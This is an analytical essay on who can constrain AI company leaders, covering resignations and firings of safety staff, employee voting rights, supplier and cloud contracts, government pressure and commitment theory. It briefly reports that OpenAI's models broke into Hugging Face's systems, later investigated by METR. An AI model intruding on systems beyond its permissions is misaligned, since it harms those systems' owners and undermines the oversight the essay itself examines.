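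Coxon had worked at Anthropic for four months and would have received his first shares after six. Mills (2026), in *Anthropic whistleblower gave up his equity to leave the company*, quotes him as saying that he no longer had anything to gain by "juicing up Anthropic's valuation". Giving up the shares made his warning easier to believe. He still owned shares in OpenAI, though, and might have risked them by criticising OpenAI under its old exit agreements.

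Anthropic's leaders largely agreed with Coxon. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* that Evan Hubinger, who leads the company's research on alignment (making AI systems do what people intend), replied that Coxon was correct and that Anthropic had no plan yet. Other colleagues publicly endorsed Coxon's concerns while keeping their jobs. Amodei said he agreed with Coxon "much more than I disagree with him", and published a plan within days.

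Сизов's *Співробітник служби безпеки OpenAI звільняється* (2026), a Ukrainian version of a TechCrunch article, describes the plan as one for more careful development. paddo objects that it was a plan to keep building, though it could be both. Altman promised on September 12 to give independent evaluators lasting access to OpenAI similar to an employee's, and later that month AI company leaders signed a non-binding safety pledge with President Trump.

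Coxon's resignation wasn't the only reason the companies acted. OpenAI's models had broken into Hugging Face's systems in July, and METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI systems, had investigated the incident. His resignation may have affected when the companies acted more than what they did, and neither agreed to stop. Coxon told Mills that he hadn't seen Anthropic compromise safety to outlast its competitors, but he was worried that it would.

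David Robinson's resignation from OpenAI had less effect. He had spent three and a half years there and led the writing of the safety reports for 12 product launches, according to The News International's *OpenAI safety leader who led 12 launch reports quits* (2026). In an essay in *The Atlantic* on October 3, he called the company's culture "broken". OpenAI releases products, looks for problems and then improves its safeguards. Robinson argued that this approach guarantees periodic failures, which grow larger as the systems become more capable. He wanted AI companies to plan as carefully as nuclear power stations or busy airports do.

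OpenAI replied that it was continuing to improve its safety measures, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Safety Employee Resigns, Saying the Company's 'Culture Is Broken'* (2026). The company promised nothing specific. A demand to change a company's culture is harder to grant than one to cancel a donation, and it would be harder for outsiders to check whether the company had complied.

### Three dismissals at OpenAI

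A company can also fire dissenters before they leave. On October 1, 2026, news broke that OpenAI had fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for allegedly mishandling sensitive information. OpenAI later accused them of a "significant breach of trust" and denied firing them for raising safety concerns, according to Bot Mutiny's *Fired OpenAI Safety Researchers Deny Wrongdoing* (2026).

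The researchers replied in an open letter, *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own* (Korbak, Wang and Balesni, 2026). Korbak, who had been OpenAI's technical contact with METR during the Hugging Face investigation, said he had tried to follow rules that OpenAI was still writing. Balesni said he had removed sensitive details from what he shared with outsiders and kept his managers informed. Wang had already asked the company to remove her access to an executive's inbox when she accidentally opened a sensitive email there. She said she had reported it within minutes.

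The public statements don't show who is right. But even justified dismissals can frighten other employees who don't know which rule their colleagues broke. Korbak and colleagues wrote that people who remained at OpenAI were afraid to do things that had been normal a month earlier, such as working closely with outside safety organisations. Karl Koch, who helps whistleblowers at AI companies, argued that the dismissals showed the danger of letting these companies police themselves (*The White House wants AI companies to police themselves*, 2026).

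The three had rare skills, but OpenAI could train its next model without them. It would have had much more trouble dismissing all 394 employees who signed the petition, or a small team its next model depended on. Even so, it seems to have worried about how the rest of the staff would react. Forlini (2026) reports in *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* that it answered the letter with an internal memo as well as a public statement.

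### Whether safety-minded staff should leave

A week after the dismissals became public, Yoshua Bengio, whose research helped make modern AI possible, urged others like Coxon and Robinson to follow their example. In *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies* (2026), Bengio argues that safety teams aren't slowing the race enough, partly because their work sometimes conflicts with the company's main goal of making the next model easier to release. He thinks shareholders, profits and competition constrain chief executives, and that adequate regulation won't arrive in time. The alternative he offers is LawZero, the nonprofit he founded to build safer AI. Canada and Germany have committed more than $200 million to it.

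Bengio is recruiting, so he has an interest in the answer. But he admits there are good reasons to stay, especially access to information and resources that the public lacks. Joe Benton, who left Anthropic shortly before Coxon resigned, gives another reason to stay in *Why I left Anthropic's safety team to hold AI companies accountable* (2026). He writes that many safety researchers fear less conscientious people will take their place if they stop.

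Simple arithmetic supports that fear. Suppose 300 of a company's 1,000 researchers would oppose releasing a dangerous model, and 100 of them leave in protest. If only 10 of their 100 replacements would object, the number of opponents falls from 300 to 210. The chief executive can then ignore the remaining opponents more safely, just as the managers of the Nigerian railway could more safely ignore their remaining customers after the most demanding ones had left.

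But opponents who never leave and never refuse work don't constrain a chief executive either. Coxon told *Time*, in a passage that Bengio quotes, that many of his former colleagues had accepted the race as inevitable and concentrated on making their own work as safe as possible. This is close to the trap Hirschman described. Such employees can even help the company, which can point to its safety team when it recruits or talks to governments.

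The effect of leaving depends largely on the person's job. When a pretraining researcher leaves, the next model becomes slightly harder to build, regardless of how the departure affects opinion inside the company. When a safety researcher leaves, the company can build the model just as quickly but has one fewer person looking for its faults. Bengio's advice is therefore more convincing for researchers who make models more capable than for people who can delay a release or alert someone who can.

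Some people can also do more from outside. Benton was joining METR because he thought the public would not support restraint while it couldn't see what the companies were doing. But METR needs people inside the companies to explain what happened, as Korbak did during the Hugging Face investigation. If everyone took Bengio's advice, outside evaluators would have to rely on employees who cared less about what they found.

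Employees could agree in advance on what would make them resign, such as the release of a model that had failed a particular safety test. They would keep their influence inside the company in the meantime, and the chief executive would know what to avoid. Organising such an agreement would be risky, though, particularly after OpenAI's dismissals.

### What shares do to the threat

Vesting rules make employees wait for their shares, so they would often lose a large sum by leaving soon. Shares they already own create a different problem, because anything that lowers the company's value costs them money. If an employee owns $10 million in stock and a safety delay reduces the price by 5 percent, she loses $500,000. She might support the delay anyway, but she has a reason to hope the test results behind it are wrong.

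The Collective Intelligence Project's *Shared Code*, which favours giving employees more power, warns that they can't always be trusted to act in the public interest when a few of them stand to gain so much. OpenAI was worth $852 billion in August 2026, so even a small stake could make an early employee rich.

Wealth can also make people more independent. An employee with $10 million in the bank can afford to resign on principle, and one who has sold her shares no longer loses money when the price falls. Anthropic's stock market listing in November 2026 should make selling easier once the usual restrictions on insiders expire. Financial pressure is probably greatest on employees about to receive or sell a lot of stock, as many at OpenAI were in November 2023. Coxon left two months before his first shares vested, which is striking partly because so few people would do it.

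### What happens when AI does the research

Scarce researchers could lose much of their leverage if AI takes over their work. When Anthropic surveyed 132 of its engineers and researchers in August 2025, they reported using its Claude models in about 60 percent of their work, but most said they could fully delegate no more than a fifth of it. The models have improved much since then, and AI now writes most of the code at the leading companies.

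AI makes it easier to replace someone who leaves. If a new researcher needs three months to catch up with her predecessor instead of six, the company loses half as much time. But AI also speeds up research, so each month of delay matters more. If a month's delay sets the company back twice as far as before, losing the researcher does as much harm as ever.

The leader could also come to need fewer people. A company that depended on 50 people instead of 1,000 could afford to reward each of them lavishly, as selectorate theory predicts leaders will do with a small coalition. Those 50 could organise more easily, but the other 950 could resign without doing the company much harm. The people who choose what to build and check the results may keep their leverage longest, although AI is getting better at these tasks too.

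According to Benton, the leading companies are trying to build systems that can improve themselves with less and less human help. If the companies succeed, employees could lose the power to stop a project just as it becomes most dangerous. Employees would do better to use their leverage now to obtain lasting rights, such as guaranteed access for outside evaluators or seats on the board.

### Directors elected by employees

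Employees of Germany's largest companies already elect half of the supervisory board, which appoints and dismisses the managers, though the shareholders' representatives can normally break a tie. The Collective Intelligence Project recommends that AI companies consider a version of this system. Brookings suggests that researchers lobby for an elected director or a council that executives must consult. Anthropic's employees can sometimes vote on one director through their own class of stock.

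In *Who should control AI?*, Griffin (2025) would go further and let employees control the board. Her model is Ginkgo Bioworks, a biotechnology company whose employees can hold shares with ten votes each. Employees lose the extra votes when they sell the shares or leave. A similar arrangement at the delivery company UPS gives employees 64 percent of the votes with about 15 percent of the shares, and employees have repeatedly defeated investors' attempts to end it. But Ginkgo's founders still own most of the shares held by employees, so for now the arrangement there mostly protects the founders.

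Griffin argues that employees hold companies to account better than nonprofits do, and cites whistleblowers at Meta, Theranos and Enron. But a whistleblower is usually one person whose colleagues mostly keep quiet, while an election goes to the majority. At OpenAI in 2023, most employees wanted Altman back. An employee-controlled board would probably never have dismissed him, and it would have shared its voters' financial reasons to avoid an expensive delay.

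A single elected director seems more promising. Employees could tell that director about a skipped safety review without going through the chief executive, which might have made OpenAI's old board less reliant on Sutskever and Murati. A secret ballot would also let employees vote against a popular leader without their colleagues knowing, whereas everyone could see who had signed the 2023 letter.

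At OpenAI, dismissing the chief executive, Sam Altman, reportedly takes two-thirds of the directors who are not employees. If staff could elect a director and chose a colleague, that director could warn the board about Altman but might not count towards the votes needed to remove him. Staff would have to elect an outsider to be sure of a vote on his removal.

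## What investors, cloud providers, suppliers and governments can force

An AI company depends on its researchers, who have no vote on its leadership, and also on the firms that supply its chips and money. Training and running its models takes a great deal of money and enormous numbers of chips, which Anthropic and OpenAI mostly rent. These firms are often richer than the AI company, yet few of them have any say in who leads it.

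An outside backer can have power over a company by voting to remove its leaders, vetoing particular decisions under a contract or the law, or withholding something the company needs. Most large backers of AI companies have only the power to withhold, which gives them no legal right to choose the chief executive. But a backer can help undo a board's decision without that right, as Microsoft did in November 2023 when it offered to hire OpenAI's staff.

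### Anthropic's largest owners without votes

After Anthropic's stock market listing, Amazon owned 14.6 percent of the company and Google owned 13.4 percent. Lichtenberg (2026) reported in *Amazon and Google will own nearly 30% of Anthropic after today’s IPO* that these stakes were worth about $161 billion and $147 billion at the listing price. Both stakes are entirely non-voting Class N stock. Delaware law gives holders of this stock a vote mainly on charter changes that would harm the class's own rights. Amazon and Google can use that vote to protect their investments, but it gives them no say over whether Dario Amodei keeps his job.

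Amazon could own much more of Anthropic by converting its notes, a form of loan, into shares. *Anthropic, Adding it Up* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) reports that Anthropic owes $6.2 billion on the notes, which convert into about 1.84 billion shares at roughly $3.37 each. Only about 293 million of these shares were issued at the listing, because the notes can't convert if doing so would take Amazon above a 12 percent ownership cap. The cap presumably uses a broader count of Anthropic's shares than the 14.6 percent figure does. Amazon may waive the cap but chose not to. If all the notes converted, Amazon would own 23.6 percent of the company but would still have no vote.

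Seven suppliers bought another $26 billion of Class N shares alongside the listing. Google and the chip designer Nvidia each paid $10 billion, and the others were AMD, Broadcom, Micron, Microsoft and an arm of the chip manufacturer TSMC.

According to Anthropic, Class N shares generally become voting shares when their owner sells them to an unrelated buyer. Amazon can't vote against the founders, but an unrelated buyer of its stake could, and might decide the vote if the founders were evenly split.

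### What Anthropic's suppliers can withhold

Anthropic's contracts give its suppliers more influence than their shares do. In March 2026, Google agreed to provide up to $20 billion more by the end of 2030. *Who Anthropic Pays, and Who Pays Anthropic* (Zinner, 2026) explains that the money depends on conditions in certain computing contracts and on Anthropic's revenue over the previous twelve months. Google can defer payment if Anthropic misses the revenue targets. After Google's purchase at the listing, $10 billion of the commitment remains. Amazon agreed to provide up to $15 billion, in steps of $5 billion, as Anthropic reaches milestones for computing capacity.

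Anthropic has agreed to lease equipment for five years, for about $125.2 billion, from Broadcom, which helps Google design its AI chips. Anthropic can pay up to $42 billion of the rent with notes instead of cash, which would make Broadcom its lender as well. Rijo found in the contract that the notes carry 9 percent interest, or 13 percent if Anthropic issues them while in breach of the agreement. The interest is added to the debt.

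KSL's *Exclusive-Broadcom to lend Anthropic up to $42 billion to lease its chips*, a Reuters report, says that some defaults could make much of the rent due at once and limit Anthropic's use of the notes to pay it. Anthropic could then lose access to Broadcom's financing when it most needed it.

Anthropic has also promised minimum payments to three cloud providers, whether or not it uses their computers. It owes Google about $121.3 billion by July 2033, Amazon at least $110 billion by April 2036, and Microsoft at least $47.2 billion by June 2033. Anthropic can end these agreements only if the provider seriously breaches them and doesn't fix the breach, although it can cancel capacity that Microsoft never delivers.

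The same three companies sell Claude to their own cloud customers. These sales made up about 44 percent of Anthropic's revenue in the first nine months of 2026, up from 11 percent in 2023. A provider that suddenly cut off computing or sales would probably break its contract, but Anthropic might run short of capacity long before a court ruled. A provider could also take less drastic steps, such as promoting its own models or declining to supply extra chips. Anthropic warns investors that the providers may prioritize their own needs or those of Anthropic's competitors.

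SpaceX can withdraw most easily. It rents computing capacity to Anthropic, at a price that will reach about $3.1 billion a month once all of it is delivered. From early 2027, either company can cancel on 90 days' notice. According to The Next Web's *Musk walks back the Anthropic Colossus deal to a six-month lease*, Musk said the short term was SpaceX's idea and that he might need the computers back if capacity became very scarce.

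Musk also wrote that SpaceX could take the computers back if Anthropic's AI harmed humanity. Fortune (2026) noted that the official announcement didn't include this condition, and the programmer Simon Willison pointed out that Musk would presumably decide what counted as harm. After the initial period, SpaceX can give notice for any reason, so Musk won't need to prove harm. This gives Musk, who heads a competing AI company, unusual leverage over Anthropic.

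| Supplier | What it could withhold from Anthropic | What it could lose |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon | Computing capacity, cloud sales and up to $15 billion in financing | Value of a $161 billion stake, and at least $110 billion in payments |
| Google | Computing capacity, cloud sales and up to $10 billion in financing | Value of a $147 billion stake, and about $121.3 billion in payments |
| Microsoft | Computing capacity and cloud sales | At least $47.2 billion in payments |
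| Broadcom | Leased equipment and up to $42 billion in notes | About $125.2 billion in rent |
| SpaceX | Computing capacity, on 90 days' notice | About $3.1 billion a month |

These disclosed terms concern revenue, deliveries, missed payments and notice, and none is triggered by a change of chief executive or a change of control. Such a clause could still exist, because Anthropic blacked out large parts of the contracts before publishing them. But securities rules let it withhold only information that isn't material to investors. A right to cut off Anthropic's chips if Amodei left would almost certainly be material, so Anthropic would have had trouble justifying blacking it out.

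### Microsoft's rights at OpenAI, and OpenAI's other suppliers

Microsoft has a stronger legal position at OpenAI than Amazon and Google have at Anthropic, because its shares carry votes. It does not have enough votes to stop the OpenAI Foundation from choosing and removing the directors.

The two companies also announced a new commercial agreement when OpenAI restructured in October 2025. Microsoft kept the right to use OpenAI's models and products until 2032, and OpenAI promised to buy another $250 billion of Microsoft's cloud services. In return, Microsoft gave up its right of first refusal to supply OpenAI's computers. It later gave up its exclusive access to OpenAI's models as well, according to *Microsoft Gives Up Exclusive Rights to OpenAI Models Amid Partnership Reset* (Malik, 2026).

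These changes both weaken and strengthen Microsoft's leverage. OpenAI can now turn to other suppliers, so Microsoft would do less damage by refusing to sell it more capacity. But Microsoft has the right to use OpenAI's models until 2032, whoever leads the company, and the new agreement allows Microsoft to develop artificial general intelligence on its own. A breakdown in the relationship would therefore hurt Microsoft less than it would have in 2023.

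OpenAI buys from several suppliers. Besides its promise to Microsoft, it reportedly agreed in 2025 to pay the software company Oracle about $300 billion over roughly five years, and it signed a seven-year contract with Amazon initially worth $38 billion. Amazon has since invested $50 billion in OpenAI for a stake of roughly 5 percent, according to Insider Monkey's *Amazon (AMZN) Paid $50 Billion for OpenAI*, which cites the *Financial Times*.

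Neither Microsoft nor OpenAI has announced a clause that depends on Altman staying or on a change of control. This is weaker evidence than at Anthropic, because OpenAI filed its draft prospectus confidentially and outsiders can't read most of its contracts. When OpenAI publishes the prospectus, investors should be able to see whether a supplier could leave after a dismissal.

### How spending commitments narrow a board's choices

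Suppliers can influence a decision about safety without threatening anyone. A company that has promised to pay for computers needs revenue, and much of it comes from new models. If the directors delay a model, the company still has to make those payments.

By November 2026, Anthropic had committed to spend about $895.4 billion, nearly all of it on computing and infrastructure, according to Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*. The payments are spread over about two decades. Cape Fear Advisors (2026), in *Anthropic, Amended*, found that Anthropic expected to pay $69.8 billion of this in the twelve months from October 2026. Anthropic could still avoid paying about $213.8 billion of the total, which either depends on conditions such as a supplier's financing or is covered by someone's right to cancel.

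A rough calculation shows how much a delay might cost. Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was about $17.0 billion, which was $5.4 billion more than in the second. Suppose it would keep growing by $5.4 billion a quarter if it released models on schedule. Suppose also that a delay would stop this growth without driving away existing customers, and that the payments to suppliers would stay the same. A delay of *n* quarters would then reduce revenue during the delay by

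5.4 × *n*(*n* + 1)/2 billion dollars

A one-quarter delay would cost $5.4 billion, about 8 percent of the year's $69.8 billion in payments. A four-quarter delay would cost $54 billion, about 77 percent. The cost rises faster than the delay because each quarter without growth leaves Anthropic further behind where it would have been.

The assumptions are debatable. Revenue might keep growing from older models, which would make the delay cheaper. But customers might move to a competitor with a better model and not come back.

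Anthropic could easily afford the shorter delay of three months, so a director could not correctly argue that it would bankrupt the company. Anthropic had about $131 billion on hand before the listing, according to Mowshowitz, and expected to keep about $117 billion from the share sales, according to Zinner's *Anthropic After the IPO* (2026). Together, these sums are more than three times the $69.8 billion due within a year.

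A delay would also reduce some costs. Anthropic spent $5.0 billion in the third quarter on short-term computing, which was much more expensive than its long-term contracts and a main cause of its $567 million operating loss. If a delay reduced demand, Anthropic could let some of the short-term contracts end. It could also use capacity set aside for training to serve existing customers or run more safety tests, since it would be paying for that capacity anyway.

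Anthropic's directors could lawfully stop developing more capable models permanently, but they would probably have to renegotiate with the suppliers, who could then demand a great deal in return. Anthropic's commitments equal about 13 years of revenue at its third-quarter rate of about $68 billion a year, or about 10 years without the conditional part, so it can meet them only if it keeps growing.

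Anthropic may soon have to make a decision of this kind. It told investors that it might "imminently" reach a threshold for AI that dramatically speeds up AI progress. The threshold is part of its Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets out its safety commitments. Anthropic's directors would have more freedom to respond if the company had signed fewer long contracts, but it might then not have had enough chips to build such a model.

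### Suppliers that depend on their customers

A supplier can't easily threaten to cut off a very large customer. Bishop (2026) reported in *Bigger than Bing or Xbox* that OpenAI brought Microsoft $10 billion of revenue in the quarter that ended in September 2026, about 11 percent of Microsoft's total. Corden (2026), in *"Around 70%" of Microsoft's AI business still depends ENTIRELY on OpenAI*, describes an analysis of Microsoft's filings that puts OpenAI's share of Microsoft's AI revenue far higher. If Microsoft cut OpenAI off, it would have to explain the lost revenue to its shareholders.

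SpaceX depends even more on one customer. It earned about $5.0 billion, or 34.5 percent of its third-quarter revenue, from a company it calls Customer B, which Bloomberg reported is Anthropic. Musk could end the contract after a disagreement with Amodei, but SpaceX would lose about a third of its revenue unless it found another tenant or used the computers itself.

Broadcom expects Anthropic to be its largest computing customer in 2027. Banks and the investment firm Blackstone have put together $63 billion to buy Broadcom's chips and lease them to Anthropic. Broadcom says in *Bank of America, Blackstone, Citi and Morgan Stanley Announce Landmark $63 Billion* (2026) that it will support the chips' residual value, up to the amount of the main loans. If Anthropic collapsed and the chips lost most of their value, Broadcom could have to cover much of the lenders' loss.

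Anthropic can also make its suppliers compete with each other. It runs Claude on chips from Amazon, Google, Nvidia and AMD and manages them as a single pool, according to *Amazon, Google and Microsoft hold $269bn of Anthropic compute contracts* (Rijo, 2026). Losing one supplier would hurt Anthropic, but it could move some of the work to the others. OpenAI had much less choice in November 2023, when Microsoft supplied its computers.

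This dependence makes it unlikely that a supplier would cut off a healthy customer to force out its chief executive. But its strength varies with the supply of chips. The AI company can find another supplier when chips are plentiful, while a supplier can rent them to someone else when they are scarce. Musk said that scarcity might make him take his computers back.

Amazon and Microsoft have also invested in both OpenAI and Anthropic, and Google, which owns shares in Anthropic, sells its own Gemini models. When one AI company does badly, these backers may recover part of their loss from its competitors. If Anthropic delayed a model, for example, Google would lose money on its shares but might win some of Anthropic's customers. Lina Khan, who opened an inquiry into such partnerships when she led the US Federal Trade Commission, said in November 2026 that they create deep conflicts of interest.

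Suppliers would have the most influence if an AI company were struggling to pay them. They could then offer easier terms in exchange for a new chief executive or a faster release, as banks sometimes do with troubled borrowers. A board that wants to be able to fund a long safety delay therefore needs plenty of cash before the delay begins, which Anthropic had in November 2026.

### Governments as customers

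Governments can also withhold business from AI companies, since they buy AI systems and decide which firms may work on public contracts. They can also pass laws that apply whether or not a company agrees.

Anthropic's dispute with the US Defense Department shows how much pressure a large customer can put on an AI company. In early 2026, Anthropic refused to let the department use Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons. The department then declared the company a supply-chain risk. The defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, said firms doing business with the military could no longer do business with Anthropic.

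Losing the department as a customer would have cost Anthropic only a small part of its revenue. The threat to other firms was more serious. Anthropic depends on Amazon, Google and Microsoft to supply its computers and sell much of its software, and all three work for the US military. If Hegseth had been able to enforce his statement in full, they would have had to choose between Anthropic and the Pentagon.

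The dispute was still unresolved in June, when Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* suggested that renewed attention to Anthropic's public benefit status could make some investors value its shares less. On August 27, a federal court in California ruled that the designation was unlawful retaliation, according to *Anthropic IPO Preview*. Anthropic's revenue grew quickly throughout the dispute, so the pressure evidently did less damage than it might have. A smaller company might have given in before a court ruled in its favor.

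In this case, the government was trying to loosen a company's restrictions on its AI. More government leverage over AI companies helps safety only if officials want more caution than the companies do.

### The White House accord and the bills in Congress

On September 29, 2026, leading AI companies signed voluntary commitments with President Trump. Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026) that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to set up internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by December 31. Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are due a month later, so the auditors will start work before those standards exist.

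Directors often rely on executives for information, as OpenAI's board did before November 2023. An auditor could give them a second source, though it has no vote on who leads the company and can't stop a release. A second source would be more useful at Anthropic or OpenAI than at SpaceX, whose directors couldn't dismiss Musk even after a damning report.

Because the accord is voluntary, the government would need another way to punish a company that ignored it. It could stop buying the company's products or criticise it in public. The Defense Department's defeat in court suggests that the government's power to use procurement as a punishment is limited, though a company might prefer to comply rather than spend months testing those limits.

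Congress could give the government the power to block dangerous AI models. By early December 2026, its members had put forward three major proposals to create a regulator with that power, according to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026). Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require companies to get approval before releasing an advanced model. The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, would put government evaluators inside AI companies and let the government limit how quickly capabilities grow. None of the proposals had become law.

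A regulator's veto over model releases would matter most at Meta and SpaceX, because neither Zuckerberg nor Musk could lawfully release a blocked model, and the regulator wouldn't need to persuade any director or investor.

Regulation could also make it less risky for a chief executive to delay a model. A chief executive who does so voluntarily may lose customers to a competitor and then lose the board's support. If a regulator applied the same test to every company, competitors with equally dangerous models would have to wait too, and investors would have less reason to blame the chief executive. Mowshowitz concluded from Anthropic's prospectus that the company would accept outside evaluators unilaterally, but would slow down only if the rest of the industry did.

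### Whether governments can reach the leaders themselves

Neither the designation of Anthropic nor the accord gave officials a say in who runs an AI company. The proposals in Congress mainly concern models and the companies that make them. A blocked release might embarrass a chief executive or lead the directors to appoint a new one, but the decision would still be theirs.

In June 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders proposed a more direct approach, a public investment fund that would receive half the share capital of large AI companies. This would make the government a major shareholder, though not necessarily a powerful one. If the fund received half of Anthropic's ordinary voting shares, it would have about a quarter of the general vote, too little to outvote the founders. At SpaceX, it couldn't remove Musk unless it received enough of the Class B shares. To give the public control, a law would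 have to change the companies' voting rules as well as their ownership.

The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) can already ask a court to ban a person who has misled investors from serving as a director or officer of a listed company. In 2018 it sued Musk over his posts about taking Tesla private and sought such a ban. He settled, giving up Tesla's chairmanship for at least three years but staying on as chief executive.

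The SEC could use this power against the leaders of Meta, Alphabet, SpaceX and Anthropic, and against Altman if OpenAI lists its shares. Musk's Class B votes wouldn't protect him from a court order. But the SEC would have to show that he deceived investors, for example by hiding a failed safety test that mattered to SpaceX's value. If he told investors the truth about a dangerous model and released it anyway, the SEC would have no case on this ground.

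## When the threat of removal makes a safety commitment credible

A chief executive who breaks a promise to hold back a dangerous model may have nothing to fear from the SEC but might still fear dismissal. Whether that fear is enough to make them keep the promise depends on who could dismiss them and what those people want.

### Promises that are costly to keep

A credible commitment is a promise that the promiser will still have reason to keep when keeping it becomes a burden. The idea owes much to the economist Thomas Schelling, who realised as a graduate student that people can gain power over an opponent by limiting their own choices. An army that has burned the bridges behind it can't retreat, so its enemy has to believe it will fight. In *Bargaining as Binding Oneself*, Schelling recalls seeing the idea applied during five years of foreign-aid and military negotiations.

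Kydland and Prescott (1977), in *Rules Rather than Discretion*, explained why even well-meaning governments abandon good plans. Suppose a government doesn't want anyone to build on a flood plain and announces that it won't pay for dams there. If people build houses anyway, protecting them becomes the best choice, so the government builds the dams. People expect this, so they build the houses. The government makes the best available decision at every stage, but it would do better with a law against building there, because then people couldn't put up houses that it would end up protecting.

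An AI company has the same problem. Suppose it promises to hold back a model that fails its safety tests, and the promise wins it recruits and goodwill worth 3. The model has a 20 percent chance of failing, and holding it back would then lose the company 10. The expected loss is 2, so the promise is worth making. But if the model fails, the company already has its recruits and can avoid the loss by releasing it. Recruits who expect this will give the company nothing for its promise. If the company could bind itself to the promise, it would gain 1 on average instead of nothing.

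In *Constitutions and Commitment*, North and Weingast (1989) describe how a ruler can become trustworthy, either by building a reputation for keeping promises or by accepting rules that leave no room to break them. They found that reputation alone rarely lasted, because rulers fighting for survival cared little about what lenders would think of them later.

England's Stuart kings gave lenders plenty of reason to doubt their promises to repay. In 1617, James I borrowed about £100,000 in London for one year at 10 percent. He paid the first year's interest but kept the principal, and the Crown didn't repay it until 1628. After the revolution of 1688, the king needed Parliament's consent to change the terms of a loan. Parliament could also audit his spending, and he could no longer dismiss judges who ruled against him. Lenders became far more willing to trust the government, and its debt grew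 from about £1 million in 1688 to £16.7 million in 1697.

According to North and Weingast, the king kept to the new rules for two reasons. He faced a credible threat of removal, because Parliament's side had already removed Charles I and James II, and Parliament had set out what would justify removing another king. He also had less need to cheat, because Parliament had agreed to raise enough tax to pay for the government.

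It also mattered that Parliament represented wealthy people, who stood to lose if the king broke his word. Stasavage (2002), in *Credible commitment in early modern Europe*, argues that giving more people a veto makes a government more trustworthy only if the country's political interests are suitably aligned. A veto doesn't reassure a lender if the people who hold it would rather not repay the loan. AI companies make their safety promises largely to the public, which has no seat on their boards.

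### What the threat of dismissal requires

The power to dismiss a chief executive will make her keep a safety promise if the people who hold that power:

- can see when she has broken the promise
- would rather she kept it
- can act together in time
- can make the dismissal stand
- have an acceptable successor

If any one of the five conditions fails, she can keep her job. Suppose each has an 80 percent chance of holding, provided the ones before it do. The chance that she loses her job for breaking the promise is then 0.8^5, or about 33 percent. If keeping the job is worth 100 to her, breaking the promise has an expected loss of about 33, so the threat is enough to stop her if she would gain 20 by breaking it, but not if she would gain 40.

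Directors struggle to detect a breach because they learn most of what they know from the executives they supervise. Weiss separates the technical skill needed to understand a system from the "policy" skill needed to foresee its effects on society. Anyone can see that losing control of an AI that aims nuclear missiles would be a disaster, but it takes an engineer to judge how likely that is. An AI that picks songs may be technically simple, but its effects on culture may be hard to predict. Founders nearly always know more about the technology than outside directors, even expert ones, because they have worked on the particular product for years. Outside directors who distrust the founders may also block something harmless.

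However, directors need no technical training to detect some breaches, such as a failure to run a promised test or publish its results. Dismissal therefore works better for enforcing promises about procedure than for enforcing promises to keep risk at an acceptable level, although the second kind matters more to the public.

Directors who see a breach may not want to remove the chief executive for it. They may own shares that would lose value in a delay, or think the chief executive is still the best person for the job. WilmerHale's finding that Altman's conduct "did not mandate removal" shows how a board can accept that something went wrong and keep its leader. A company can appoint directors without shares, but it can't make them think a broken promise outweighs everything else. The threat of a smaller penalty, such as losing a bonus or the chairmanship, may be more credible because carrying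 it out would do the company less harm.

Removing a leader can come too late, because nobody can recall a model once its developer has let the public download it. Voting rules can also slow a board down. Fried and Reiter (2026), in *AI Corporate Governance and Ben & Jerry's Risk*, found that Anthropic's charter, as it stood early that year, allowed an agreement with investors to require the support of 61 percent of the directors, or of the investors' own director, for certain decisions. The trust's directors were four of the seven, or 57 percent, too few to reach 61 percent on their own. The agreement was secret, so outsiders couldn't tell whether dismissing the chief executive was one of those decisions. But the threat of dismissal can work if the chief executive expects it to be carried out, even if the dismissal would come too late to prevent the harm. A body that can halt a release, like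 the OpenAI Foundation's safety committee, can also give directors time to decide.

OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman in November 2023 but couldn't make the dismissal stand. A dismissal might be more likely to stand if the chief executive had broken a published promise. Employees could compare the promise with what the chief executive had done, whereas OpenAI's staff had only a vague statement about Altman's candour. Some employees might also have joined the company because of the promise. They would still have to decide whether it mattered more to them than their shares.

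The successor has to be acceptable both to the people the company depends on and to the directors who want the promise kept. After the English civil war, for example, Parliament's side abolished the monarchy, but its replacement failed and the Stuarts were back on the throne by 1660. In 1688, by contrast, Parliament had acceptable successors in William and Mary, and it changed the rules when it gave them the crown.

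A new chief executive would face the same competitors and computing costs as the old one, so she might want to break the safety promise too. The board could ask her to commit to it before appointing her. She would also know that her predecessor had been removed for breaking it, which is probably a stronger reason to keep it than anything in her contract.

### Safety mostly benefits outsiders

Selectorate theory predicts that leaders who depend on larger coalitions provide more public goods, but this holds only for benefits that the coalition's members share. Most people who benefit from AI safety have no part in choosing the leader of an AI company.

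Suppose a safety measure costs $10 million and is worth $1 to each of 100 million people. Its total benefit is $100 million, ten times its cost. But if a chief executive needs the support of ten directors who care only about themselves, paying for the measure gains her only $10 of goodwill from them. She could gain as much by giving each director $1.

| Whose support the leader needs | What the measure is worth to them |
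|---|---|
| 10 directors | $10 |
| 10 directors and 1,000 employees | $1,010 |
| 10 million people | $10 million |
| 10 directors who value $1 for a stranger at one cent | About $10 million |

If everyone cares only about themselves, the coalition needs 10 million members before the measure is worth its cost to them. Adding 1,000 employees barely helps and could do harm. If those employees own 10 percent of the company, the measure costs them $1 million, so each would lose $1,000 to gain $1. The chief executive would then have 1,000 more supporters who wanted her to drop it.

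The last row of the table shows a much easier way to get the same result. A director who values a dollar that goes to a stranger at one cent would value the measure at about $1 million, and ten such directors would together value it at its full cost. This is the best argument for choosing directors who care about the public instead of giving votes to more insiders. It also supports Gallagher and Hanson's view that who belongs to a coalition matters at least as much as its size.

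The calculation is too pessimistic about some kinds of safety. Customers will pay for a model that doesn't leak their data, so the company gets some of the benefit. Insiders would also die in a global catastrophe, which gives them a personal reason to prevent one, but that may not outweigh the value of their shares. If a delay would lose an employee $500,000 and she values her own life at $10 million, it would have to reduce her risk of death by five percentage points to be worth it to her. Delays that reduce the risk by much less could still be worth far more to everyone else than they cost the company.

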